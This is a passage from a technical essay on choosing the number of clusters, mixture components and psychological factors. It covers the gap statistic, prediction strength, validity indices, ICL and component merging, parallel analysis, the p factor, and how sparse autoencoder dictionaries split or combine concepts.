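
Suppose half the points lie evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1. With unlimited data, the values are:

| K | W, two groups | W, even spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
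| 1 | 0.2033 | 0.0833 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0.00083 | 0.0208 | **3.22** |
| 3 | 0.00052 | 0.0093 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 0.00021 | 0.0052 | 3.22 |

The rule selects two clusters. The gap is just as large at four, where each group has split in half, because an evenly spread group divides exactly as the artificial data do. On this method, there is evidence of a cluster when W falls by more than it would in featureless data.

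*Prediction strength*, which Tibshirani and Walther published in 2005, measures how well clusterings of different samples agree. The analyst divides the data into two halves and clusters each into K groups, then assigns the points in the second half again, using the centres from the first. For each cluster originally found in the second half, the analyst calculates the share of pairs of points that the new assignment also puts together. The lowest share is the prediction strength, and analysts usually choose the largest K for which it stays above about 0.8.

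In the example, the two halves of the data agree perfectly at K = 2. At K = 3, one half may split the left group while the other splits the right. Only about half the pairs in the undivided left group then stay together, so prediction strength falls to 0.5 and the method rejects three clusters.

Here the evidence for a cluster is a boundary that returns in a new sample, which need not be a gap in the data. For points spread evenly along a line, k-means cuts near the middle every time, so prediction strength accepts two clusters where the gap statistic reports one. (Repeatability as evidence for units comes up again with sparse autoencoders.)

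### How often the rules succeed

The classic comparison is by Milligan and Cooper, who tested 30 rules in 1985. They simulated 108 datasets of 50 points, each with two to five well-separated groups, and applied four hierarchical clustering methods, which made 432 cases. The best rule, the Calinski–Harabasz index, found the right number in 390 of them, or 90%. It compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them:

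CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [S / (n − K)]

B is the sum of squared distances from the cluster centres to the overall centre, with each cluster weighted by its size. S is the sum of squared distances from the points to the centres of their own clusters. The analyst picks the K with the highest value.

Counting how often an index picks the correct K can be misleading. Simpson and colleagues describe a dataset with four groups where k-means gives a better partition with three clusters than with four. So they measured how often each of 26 indices chose the candidate partition closest to the known groups. They used eight clustering algorithms and two collections of simulated data. The older collection has 972 datasets with compact, well-separated groups. The new one has 16,177 datasets and allows some overlap, background noise and up to 50 groups.

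| Index | Older, simpler data | Newer, harder data |
|---|---|---|
| Calinski–Harabasz | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| Silhouette | 79.6% | 57.2% |
| Davies–Bouldin | 54.0% | 47.6% |
| Dunn | 63.2% | 39.7% |
| Ratkowsky–Lance | 21.7% | 16.3% |

The silhouette index compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It was the most successful index on the harder data, but it still missed the best partition in more than two cases out of five. The conditions were favourable, since the groups were roughly round and at most 10% of points had their nearest neighbour in another group. Simpson and colleagues also dropped the 11.5% of cases in which an algorithm had produced no reasonably good partition for the index to choose.

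When an index missed the right answer, it often came close. On the harder data, the silhouette's ranking of all the candidate partitions had an average correlation of 0.69 with their ranking by agreement with the known groups. Ratkowsky–Lance and two other indices failed systematically, because they tended to rise or fall steadily as K changed, regardless of how good the partition was.

For all but 13 of the 16,177 datasets, at least one index identified the best partition from at least one algorithm. This is little help in practice, because someone who doesn't already know the correct clusters can't tell which index to use.

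### When the labels are not clusters

In simulations, the groups exist because someone built them into the data. Benchmarks made from real data usually use labels from classification tasks, and those classes may not form clusters at all. A clustering method could then score low because the labels don't match the clusters in the data.

Färber, Günnemann and colleagues made this case in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings* (2010), using a standard collection of handwritten digits. The labels define ten classes, but careful inspection turned up almost 30 meaningful groups, because people write the same digit in different ways. For example, some start a 9 at the upper right and others lower down. The final curve of a 9 can also closely resemble that of a 3, so a method that uses only the end of the pen's path will merge the two.

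They also clustered 110,250 photographs of 1,000 objects by colour. DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points, found 370 clusters and left about half the photographs unassigned. Photographs of three similar packets of baking mix ended up in two clusters, one with 46 front views of all three packets and the other with 66 views of their sides and backs. The algorithm had both split and merged the labelled objects, but the two clusters are easy to describe in a few words.

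These examples show that a sensible cluster can disagree with a label. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because Färber and colleagues picked them out by eye, and it is easy to find a description for a group after seeing it. Another of their clusters joined a can of red play dough with a can of yellow because the colour data recorded only seven hues. Neither the labels nor the algorithm caused that merge, and a different K would not necessarily have separated the cans.

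Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, looked for a systematic way to tell good benchmarks from bad ones. They adjusted six common indices to make scores comparable across datasets of different sizes and dimensions, then applied them to the labels of 96 public datasets. For indices without a natural upper limit, they calibrated the scale using scatterplots in which 34 people had judged whether they saw one cluster or more.

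Real datasets have no agreed true clusters, so Jeon and colleagues instead tested these scores against the best agreement with the labels that any of nine clustering methods achieved on each dataset. On one measure of agreement, rankings of the datasets by the adjusted Calinski–Harabasz index and by this best agreement had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the unadjusted index.

The ranking of the algorithms depended on how well the datasets' labels matched clusters. DBSCAN ranked eighth of the nine methods across all 96 datasets, but first on the best-matched third of them. A benchmark whose labels match clusters poorly can therefore make a good clustering method look bad.

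However, the substitute can't distinguish labels that form no clusters from labels that form clusters of a kind all nine methods miss. A poor match also doesn't make the labels wrong for every purpose. Jeon and colleagues mention leopards and cheetahs, which look so alike that their pictures may form a single cluster, even though people recognise two species. If the aim is to recover the categories people use, dropping such datasets from the benchmark makes the task look easier than it is.

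### Merging components after fitting

An analyst can keep a mixture model that predicts well without treating each of its components as a cluster. The extra Gaussians added under BIC to fit an irregular group usually overlap, so the analyst can find them and merge them into one cluster.

The signal is uncertainty about membership. Let tᵢₖ be the probability, under the fitted model, that observation i came from component k. The total uncertainty is the entropy

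E = −Σᵢ Σₖ tᵢₖ log tᵢₖ

An observation adds 0.06 to E if its probabilities of belonging to two components are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 if both are 0.5. *Model-based Clustering* (2018) notes that mixtures suit clustering better when observations can be assigned unambiguously, so when E is small.

The *integrated completed likelihood* (ICL), which Biernacki, Celeux and Govaert proposed in 2000, builds this into the choice of K. With BIC written so that lower is better, a common version is

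ICL = BIC + 2E

The extra term changes what the model has to predict. BIC starts from log L, the log-probability of the observations. Subtracting E from log L gives the log-probability of the observations and their component labels together, averaged over the labels' probabilities. A component that improves the description of the data but leaves doubt about which observations belong to it can raise log L and lower this average.

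Two Gaussian groups of equal size and spread show where the line falls. Let their means be d standard deviations apart. Recording which group an observation belongs to costs log 2, or 0.69 nats. In return, the model can describe the observation with a narrow curve instead of one wide curve that covers both groups, and this saves ½ log(1 + d²/4) nats on average. With unlimited data, ICL therefore selects two components only if

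½ log(1 + d²/4) > log 2, that is, d > 2√3 ≈ 3.46

BIC selects two at any distance above zero, given enough data.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Peaks in the density | Best possible assignment | BIC selects | ICL selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 73% correct | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 89% correct | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 93% correct | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 98% correct | 2 | 2 |

ICL is good at keeping an irregular group whole. In the earlier example of a skewed group, the two Gaussians overlap so heavily that adding the second increases the entropy penalty far more than it improves the fit, so ICL selects one component at any sample size. But it merges real groups for the same reason. The average heights of men and women differ by roughly two standard deviations, so ICL would select a single group of adults from heights alone, however many people were measured. It still selects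 one group when the averages are three standard deviations apart, even though the density then has two clear peaks.

Baudry, Raftery and colleagues (2010) separated the two decisions in *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering*. They first choose the number of components by BIC, then repeatedly merge the pair whose union reduces E the most, until one cluster is left. Suppose an observation has probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of belonging to components A, B and C, which contributes 0.94 to E. Joining A and B leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the contribution to 0.33. Joining A and C leaves 0.6 and 0.4 and lowers it only to 0.67. If most observations are like this one, A and B merge first.

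Merging clusters doesn't change the fitted distribution, because a merged cluster keeps all its Gaussians. Predictive loss is therefore the same whether the analyst reports eight clusters or three, so the analyst needs another criterion to choose the number. Baudry and colleagues suggest using the number that ICL selects, or looking for an elbow in the plot of entropy against K.

Hennig, also in 2010, compared several other merging rules. One merges components if their combined density has a single peak. Two equal Gaussians meet this condition if their means are at most two standard deviations apart, a much lower threshold than ICL's 3.46. On Hennig's mixture of five Gaussians, this rule leaves four clusters, and a rule that also merges components separated by a shallow valley in the density leaves three. The researcher has to decide how deep a valley must be to count as a boundary.

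Merging should work well in Chaumeny and colleagues' case, where a correlated group is split into fragments, because neighbouring fragments overlap. It can't undo the opposite error, where BIC selects a single Gaussian for two real groups, because that Gaussian doesn't show where to separate them.

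## How many factors does a psychological test measure?

Analysts who merge components can choose the number of clusters after fitting a model. Designers of psychological tests have less freedom, because the number of factors, K, usually determines how many scores each person receives, and clinicians and employers read those scores as traits. Psychologists have several rules for choosing K, but these often give different answers, and researchers often overrule them.

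### From eigenvalues to random data

The oldest rules for choosing the number of factors use the eigenvalues of the correlations between questions. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between people lies along one dimension. Each question is standardised to have a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of a 25-question test add up to 25. The rule named after Henry Kaiser keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variation than a single question does. In 1966 Raymond Cattell proposed the scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst keeps the dimensions that come before the curve levels off.

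Kaiser's rule takes no account of chance. If 25 questions had nothing to do with one another, every eigenvalue would be 1 in the whole population, but accidental correlations in a sample would push several of them above 1. For n people and p unrelated questions, the largest is about

(1 + √(p/n))²

which is 1.63 for 25 questions and 328 people.

John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, measures the real eigenvalues against these accidental ones. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it, the analyst

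1. simulates many datasets of the same size as the real one, with the same variances but no correlations;
2. finds the 95th percentile of the largest simulated eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on (Horn used the mean);
3. keeps each real factor in turn as long as its eigenvalue exceeds the matching threshold.

Alghamdi, Alrasheed and colleagues (2026), in *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, applied this method to 328 Saudi adults' answers to an Arabic translation of the PID-5-BF, a 25-question form. The form comes from an alternative model of personality disorders in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In theory, it measures five traits with five questions each: negative affectivity (worry and strong emotions), detachment (withdrawal from others), antagonism, disinhibition (acting on impulse)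 and psychoticism (odd thoughts and perceptions).

| Factor | Eigenvalue | Threshold from random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.280 | 1.616 |
| 2 | 1.977 | 1.511 |
| 3 | 1.737 | 1.440 |
| 4 | 1.382 | 1.375 |
| 5 | 1.092 | 1.329 |
| 6 | 1.031 | 1.276 |
| 7 | 0.977 | 1.232 |

Kaiser's rule gives six factors. Parallel analysis gives four, because the fifth eigenvalue, 1.09, is below the threshold of 1.33 from random data. The scree plot drops steeply after the first factor and less steeply after the fourth, so it could support one or four. None of these rules clearly gives the five factors that the theory requires.

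Four is also an uncertain answer. The fourth factor passes the test by only 0.007, and a large first factor makes it harder for later ones to pass. The first four factors take up 12.4 of the 25 units of variance, so the other 21 dimensions average 0.60 each, whereas the eigenvalues of random data average 1. A newer method, the next eigenvalue sufficiency test, avoids this problem by simulating data that already contain the factors accepted so far.

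Alghamdi and colleagues kept five factors, partly because a five-factor model fitted acceptably. They relied on the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a fit index that measures misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √max(F/df − 1/(n − 1), 0)

F measures how far the model's correlations are from the observed ones, and df is the number of observed variances and correlations minus the number of parameters. Researchers often accept values of the index up to 0.08, and the five-factor model scored 0.068, but it missed the usual cut-offs on three other indices. Alghamdi and colleagues do not report the fit of a four-factor model, so the acceptable score gives no reason to prefer five factors to four.

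The loadings suggest that the theory fits badly for psychoticism. When Alghamdi and colleagues extracted five factors without assigning questions to them in advance, the psychoticism factor depended mainly on one question, about having thoughts that others call strange, which had a loading of 0.70. No other question had a loading above 0.31 on that factor. The question about seeing things that weren't there had a loading of 0.004, although hallucinations are central to what psychiatrists mean by psychoticism. In the model that did assign questions in advance, psychoticism correlated 0.76 with negative affectivity, so a four-factor solution might well have merged the two.

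### When researchers overrule the count

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit leadership and multidimensional imitation*, by contrast, kept fewer factors than parallel analysis suggested. They asked 912 Chinese students whether they saw certain classmates as informal leaders, and how much they imitated other students' study methods, behaviour, group decisions and emotions. Parallel analysis gave six factors, but Zhang and colleagues kept five, the number of scales they had designed, because the sixth explained little variance, overlapped with the others and had no clear meaning.

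There were now as many factors as intended concepts, but the two did not correspond. Questions about imitating study methods were still split between two factors, one of which also contained the questions about group decisions.

Both decisions are defensible, because a score that nobody can interpret is of little use and earlier research on a questionnaire is evidence too. But if researchers keep five factors whether the rule gives four or six, they are not using the rule to test their theory. The published number then mostly reflects what they expected, so another "five-factor structure" supports the theory less than it seems to.

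Researchers in other fields also have to choose how many factors to keep. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) analyses measurements of computer code, such as its size and how strongly its parts depend on each other. Parallel analysis gave 21 factors, which the paper links to the method's tendency to find too many in very large datasets. The paper tentatively keeps seven. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) keeps five factors of benchmark scores, although in one version of the data a sixth narrowly met the criterion for keeping it.

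In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, Han and Adolphs (2024) had no expected number of factors. For ratings of everyday emotions, six standard criteria suggested one, two, six or eight factors. They then fitted models to half the data and tested them on the other half, and any number from two to five seemed reasonable. They chose four because a three-factor solution changed when they left out some of the rating scales.

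The rules sometimes agree. In *Validation of the Arabic Version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory-HSS*, a study of Tunisian medical residents, three rules all gave the three factors that the original questionnaire was designed to measure. The structure was unusually clear, with several loadings of 0.98 or more.

| Data | Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis | Other criteria | Expected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
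| Maladaptive traits, Saudi adults | 6 | 4 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Imitation, Chinese students | 5 | 6 | scree plot: 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Software measurements | 5 | 21 | scree plot: 2–7 | 6 | 7 |
| Burnout, Tunisian doctors | 3 | 3 | prediction error: 3 | 3 | 3 |

One version of parallel analysis uses all the variance in the answers to each question, and another uses only the variance shared with answers to other questions. *Multidimensionality of hallucination-like experiences* reports that, for a questionnaire on these experiences, the first version gave three factors and the second gave five.

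A factor can also exceed the random threshold and still be tiny. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale*, the fourth factor had an eigenvalue of 0.36, above the threshold of 0.23, while the first had an eigenvalue of 14.97. (Kaiser's cut-off of 1 does not apply to these eigenvalues because they use only shared variance.) Parallel analysis can show that a factor is larger than chance would produce, but a test designer also has to decide whether it is large enough to be worth scoring.

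### Simulated tests with a known answer

Simulations can show how often each rule finds the right number of factors. *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013) found that parallel analysis was the most consistently accurate of the ten, and that rules with a fixed eigenvalue cut-off did poorly.

Whether parallel analysis tends to find too many factors or too few depends on the simulated data. In a 1986 comparison by Zwick and Velicer, about 65% of its errors were overestimates. *Dimensionality assessment in ordinal data* simulated answers on rating scales, and parallel analysis found the right number of factors in only 54.5% of cases and too few in 44.8%. Exploratory graph analysis, which builds a network of related questions and looks for clusters in it, was right in 71.0%. Both methods became much less accurate when loadings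 were weak and the factors were strongly correlated.

Simple arithmetic shows why correlated factors merge. Suppose a test measures two traits with six questions each, every question has a loading of 0.5 on its own trait, and the traits have a correlation of φ. The second eigenvalue in the population is

1 − 0.5² + 6 × 0.5² × (1 − φ) = 0.75 + 1.5(1 − φ)

The second eigenvalue is 2.25 when the traits are uncorrelated, and parallel analysis easily detects the second trait. When φ = 0.8, the eigenvalue is only 1.05. This is below the roughly 1.3 that 12 unrelated questions would produce in a sample of 250 people, so parallel analysis will usually find only one trait. *An Evaluation of the Replicable Factor Analytic Solutions Algorithm for Variable Selection* reports a simulation with four factors and 300 people. Parallel analysis recovered all four factors when they were uncorrelated, but only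 one or two when the correlations between them rose to 0.6.

Researchers can also choose K directly by predictive loss, as Haslbeck and van Bork (2024) propose in *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*. They use cross-validation, and each candidate model predicts every answer of the people left out of the fitting from their other answers. If P is the inverse of the model's correlation matrix, the weight of question j in predicting question i is

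−Pᵢⱼ / Pᵢᵢ

They choose the K with the lowest average error.

In the earlier example of two verbal and two numerical tests, the tests within each pair have a correlation of 0.64 and the pairs are unrelated. The two-factor model predicts vocabulary as 0.64 times the reading score, and its average squared error is 0.59. A single factor can capture only one of the pairs. It predicts the other two tests no better than their averages do, so its average squared error is about 0.80.

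In Haslbeck and van Bork's simulations, this method slightly outperformed parallel analysis, AIC, BIC, RMSEA and exploratory graph analysis. Among the best methods, it was also the least sensitive to the form of the true factor model.

*A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) independently tested methods including Haslbeck and van Bork's and a related one that predicts the correlations in held-out data. It simulated the answers of samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 people to questions that had two or four possible answers and measured one, three or five factors. The loadings were 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, the correlations between factors were 0, 0.4 or 0.8, and each combination had 1,000 datasets.

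With three or five factors, both predictive methods were consistently among the more accurate. When the factors were uncorrelated and the loadings were 0.8, they found the right number at least 95% of the time, but so did parallel analysis and several other methods. When the factors correlated at 0.8 and the loadings were 0.65 or less, no method found the right number in more than about 40% of datasets.

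Prediction did worse when there was only one factor. Parallel analysis was almost always right with 500 or more people. Both predictive methods were less accurate than parallel analysis at every sample size, and larger samples did not help them. When they erred, they kept too many factors, as one would expect from cross-validation given its similarity to AIC. Choosing K by prediction is therefore particularly likely to split a concept when a test measures a single trait.

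These simulations were also easier than real questionnaires in that each question depended on only one factor. The most accurate methods overall were Bayesian ones that assume this, so their advantage may not carry over to real tests.

### Nearest the truth or best at predicting

Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, doubt that real questionnaires have a true number of factors. Answers depend on a few major influences and countless minor ones, so an exact model might need infinitely many factors. They therefore define two goals for choosing the number of factors, K. One is to find the K nearest the truth, which describes the population reasonably well, and substantially better than one factor fewer, when adding another factor would not improve the description substantially. The other is to find the K that generalises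 best, which has the lowest error on a new sample from the same population.

The two can differ because the error on new data has two parts:

error on new data ≈ approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error that would remain if the researcher could fit the model to the whole population. It falls as K grows and does not depend on the sample. Estimation error comes from fitting the parameters to a limited number of people. It rises with K and falls as the sample grows.

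For a 30-question test, moving from three factors to four adds 27 free parameters. Each parameter usually worsens predictions by 1/(2n) nats per person, where n is the number of people in the study, so the fourth factor worsens them by 27/(2n). If a minor fourth influence improves the description of each person's answers by 0.02 nats, including it improves predictions only when the study has more than 675 people. Predictive fit therefore favours three factors in a study of 300 people and four in a study of 3,000, even though the people in both have the same traits.

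Preacher and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with one to five major factors and many minor ones. With 100 people, the K that predicted best was usually the number of major factors. With more people, that K was larger, sometimes substantially. AIC was best at finding the K that predicted best. The lower end of the 90% confidence interval for RMSEA was best at finding the number of major factors, and it worked at every sample size they tried.

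*Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) notes that, in the classical setting, the number of factors that gives the best estimates becomes the true number as the sample grows. This result requires the true number of factors to be finite. If endlessly many minor influences affect test scores, adding another factor will always improve the estimates once the sample is large enough.

Preacher and colleagues then analysed real answers from Colorado high school students to 30 questions about their values. The designers intended the questions to measure how much students valued three things: academic achievement, social love and independence. The researchers fitted the models to answers from 212 students and scored the models on answers from another 213.

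| K | BIC | AIC | RMSEA, lower bound | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **17,244.8** | 16,852.1 | 0.051 | −8,219.4 |
| 4 | 17,293.4 | 16,810.0 | **0.044** | −8,208.5 |
| 5 | 17,357.5 | 16,786.9 | 0.037 | −8,209.3 |
| 6 | 17,427.3 | 16,772.8 | 0.030 | −8,202.8 |
| 7 | 17,508.3 | 16,773.2 | 0.025 | **−8,198.5** |
| 8 | 17,578.5 | **16,766.2** | 0.013 | −8,210.2 |

BIC selects the three factors that the designers intended, AIC selects eight, and held-out likelihood selects seven. The RMSEA bound selects four under Preacher and colleagues' rule, which takes the first number of factors with a bound below 0.05, although they describe it as favouring three. The fourth factor includes questions from all three intended scales, so it is neither a new value nor a clean split of an old one.

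The evidence for exactly seven factors is weak. Seven factors score better than three by a total of 20.9 nats over 213 students. That is about 0.1 nats per student, which makes a student's whole set of 30 answers roughly 10% more probable. The advantage over four factors is half as large. The score also rises and falls irregularly as the number of factors increases, and another random division of the students could have favoured a different number.

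When the two goals conflict, Preacher and colleagues recommend the model that generalises better, provided that it fits acceptably and its factors remain interpretable. Deciding whether factors are interpretable requires the judgment that the rules were supposed to replace. They also call that model's number of factors the "most replicable", which can mislead. The fitted loadings can predict new people's answers well, giving a high held-out likelihood, even if a fresh analysis of those people would produce different factors.

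### Traits at several levels

Psychologists have long disagreed about how many factors personality has. Hans Eysenck asked in the title of a 1991 article whether it has 16, 5 or 3 dimensions, and other researchers have since argued for two or six. Cattell's account has 16 fairly narrow traits, including warmth, dominance and tension. The five-factor account has extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In 1997 John Digman combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) into one broader factor, and extraversion and openness into another.

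Lewis Goldberg showed in 2006 how to connect such accounts from the top down. The researcher extracts one factor from the data, then starts again and extracts two, then three, and so on. At each level the researcher scores everyone on every factor, then calculates the correlations between scores at neighbouring levels. A correlation near 1 means that a factor is almost the same at both levels. A broad factor has split if it has sizeable correlations with two factors on the level below.

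In the example of the verbal and numerical tests, general ability at the top level might be an equal mixture of the two abilities. If these are independent and equally variable, each has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the general score. Goldberg's method resembles linking topic models with different values of K. The method describes how the levels are related but does not show that general ability causes the other two.

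People can recognise traits at each of these levels. They may describe someone as outgoing in general, or as warm with friends but reluctant to take charge. A career adviser may need the second description, while a researcher who compares thousands of people may prefer the first. Which description predicts best depends on the size of the sample as well as the people in it. Preacher and colleagues argue that a small sample favours a few broad factors and a large one can support many narrow ones, even if both come from the same population.

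The levels do not always nest, because adding a factor can change the meaning of the existing ones as well as divide them. The six-factor account of Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, but it also changes what other factors cover. For example, a quick temper, which the five-factor account usually places under neuroticism, becomes part of low agreeableness.

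A recognisable factor may also reflect something other than a trait. In the Saudi study, three antagonism questions, about hurting, using and taking advantage of people, had their largest loadings on the antagonism factor. They were also the three on which more than half the participants gave the lowest possible answer. The other two antagonism questions, about craving attention and dealing with less important people, loaded only weakly on it. The factor may represent antagonism, or it may partly represent reluctance to admit to behaviour others condemn. Alghamdi and colleagues raise the second possibility but did not measure how strongly participants wanted to make a good impression.

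Han and Adolphs found a factor combining disgust, fear, surprise and anger in data on everyday emotions collected during the COVID pandemic, but not in ratings of short stories and videos. Scores on the factor generally declined over the study, with a peak at the survey closest to the killing of George Floyd in 2020. The factor described real differences in what people felt, but it might not have appeared in data from a calmer year.

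### The general factor of psychopathology

The top level of such a hierarchy is especially controversial in research on mental illness. People with one disorder are more likely to have others, and symptoms of quite different disorders tend to be positively correlated. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor of psychopathology, or *p factor*, that raises the risk of all these disorders.

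Researchers usually represent it with a bifactor model, in which each symptom depends on the general factor g and on at most one narrower factor s:

xᵢ = λᵢg + γᵢs + εᵢ

Here λᵢ and γᵢ are the symptom's loadings on the two factors and εᵢ is noise. The narrower factors might represent anxiety and depression, or aggression and drug use. They account for correlations that the general factor leaves unexplained within a group of symptoms.

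The case for p rests partly on evidence from outside the model. In a 2014 study of about 1,000 New Zealanders followed since birth, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues found that people with higher p scores had more difficulties in daily life, more mental illness in their families and worse developmental histories. In December 2025 Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues published a genetic analysis of 14 psychiatric disorders in *Nature*, with more than a million cases. Five genetic factors explained about two thirds of the genetic variance in the average disorder. This is strong evidence that different disorders share causes, but finding five factors falls well short of showing that one cause underlies them all.

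The 2026 Saudi data have the same general pattern for personality problems. The five traits in Alghamdi and colleagues' model all correlated positively with each other (0.35 to 0.76), and the first eigenvalue accounted for 29% of the variance. When 52 people retook the test about two weeks later, the total score was more stable than any trait score. But agreeing with any of the 25 questions counts as a sign of a problem, so a person who tends to agree with statements would score high on every trait. Alghamdi and colleagues treat the total only as a summary of overall burden.

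Much of the published support for p comes from the good fit of bifactor models. This is weak evidence, partly because adding a general factor can leave a model's predictions unchanged. Suppose a model has three correlated factors, such as internalising problems, externalising problems and thought disorder, with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A single general factor with loadings of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 on the three reproduces all the correlations exactly, since each correlation is the product of two loadings (for example, 0.87 × 0.69 = 0.6). The models with and without this higher-order general factor give the same probability to any data, old or new, so predictive loss cannot distinguish between them.

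Bifactor models are also flexible. In *Quantifying Parsimony in Structural Equation Modeling*, Preacher (2006) defined a model's *fitting propensity* as its average ability to fit diverse patterns of data, and showed that models with the same number of parameters can differ in it. AIC and BIC count parameters, so they don't account for such differences. In 2017, Bonifay and Cai fitted several models to random patterns of categorical answers and found that the bifactor model was unusually good at fitting them.

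Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended this work to continuous data. They drew 10,000 random tables of correlations among 16 variables from all mathematically possible tables, then fitted models with matched numbers of parameters. Bifactor models with three, four and five narrow factors all had 48 parameters, but they reached a chosen level of fit on 41.7%, 35.0% and 29.6% of the tables, respectively. Models with fewer narrow factors fitted more tables because each factor covered more variables. Three narrow factors could together adjust 35 of the 120 correlations, while five could adjust 18.

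However, the fit threshold was very lenient, allowing a discrepancy F of up to 4. With 88 degrees of freedom and 1,000 simulated people, an F of 4 corresponds to an RMSEA of at least 0.21, far above the usual limit of 0.08. The ranking of the models did not depend on this threshold, so the experiment is good evidence that some models are more flexible than others, but it does not show that a bifactor model would pass an ordinary fit test on random correlations.

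Bader and Moshagen argued in 2022 that bifactor models are flexible only because they have more parameters, which standard indices can correct for. Bonifay and colleagues object that Bader and Moshagen did not compare models with equal numbers of parameters. The teams also sampled different data, with Bader and Moshagen using a restricted region of possible correlations and Bonifay and colleagues allowing any mixture of positive and negative ones. Psychiatric symptoms rarely have strong negative correlations, so flexibility in fitting data with such correlations matters less for p than flexibility in fitting realistic data. In one of Bonifay and colleagues' comparisons, a common bifactor variant was about as flexible as a model with five correlated factors and the same number of parameters. If one of these two models fit real data better, that would be some evidence for it.

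The stronger objection to p is that its content changes between studies. Bonifay and colleagues cite research in which the loadings on the general factor were markedly inconsistent and some narrow factors had loadings near or below zero. Researchers who repeatedly find good fit may therefore be measuring somewhat different things under the same name. A total symptom score can still help predict who will need help, but the case for a single underlying cause is much weaker.

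Symptoms could also be correlated because they cause one another. Insomnia can lead to fatigue, and fatigue to poor concentration and low mood. A general factor might fit data from such a chain well, even though the symptoms had no common cause. Treatment trials can help distinguish between these explanations. A treatment that acts only on sleep should relieve the other symptoms if insomnia causes them, but leave them largely unchanged if all the symptoms reflect a shared cause.

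## What happens to a concept as a feature dictionary grows?

A psychologist can fit one model for a broad trait and another for its narrower parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has only one dictionary, so a general feature and its special cases must share it. Enlarging the dictionary improves reconstruction. Some of the new features represent concepts that the smaller dictionary missed, but others only combine or divide concepts it already had.

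### Why combining concepts lowers the loss

The SAE loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity penalty, which here is the sum of the nonnegative feature activations. Each feature's direction has length 1. Otherwise, longer directions and smaller activations would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of the penalty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the network has one direction for each colour and shape, all six directions are perpendicular, and every input has one colour and one shape, each at intensity 1. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs a blue square with two activations of 1. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only its blue-square feature. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length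 √2, so that feature's activation is about 1.41.

| Dictionary | Features | Active on one input | Sum of activations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The penalty on every input is 0.59λ lower with the nine combinations than with the six simpler concepts, although most people would use the six to describe the inputs. Held-out data don't correct this, because the combinations reduce the penalty by the same amount for a new blue square as for an old one. The penalty also shrinks each activation slightly, so neither reconstruction is exact, but the combinations still have the lower loss.

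Many recent SAEs limit how many features can be active instead of using a penalty. Combining features helps in these SAEs too, since a single blue-square feature leaves room for another feature that reduces the error.

A small dictionary limits the effect. Ten colours and ten shapes have 100 combinations, so a dictionary with 20 features can represent every input only by keeping colours and shapes separate. A larger dictionary removes this limit, but varying intensity can still favour separate features. If an input contains blue at intensity 1 and square at 0.5, the blue-square feature leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. The separate features can reconstruct the input exactly, so they have the lower loss when λ is small.

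### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues looked for these effects in eight dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Their sizes ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, doubling at each step. As the dictionaries grew, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0, the average number of active features, rose only from 35 to 44.

To find out what the added features did, the researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a feature lowers the smaller dictionary's error, the feature carries new information and they call it novel. If the error rises, the dictionary now represents the same information twice, and they call the feature a reconstruction feature. It can replace similar features in the smaller dictionary.

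Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were novel. One of them responds to the phrase *make sure*. The smallest dictionary does miss something in text where this feature is active, since its average error is 3.29 there and 2.70 elsewhere.

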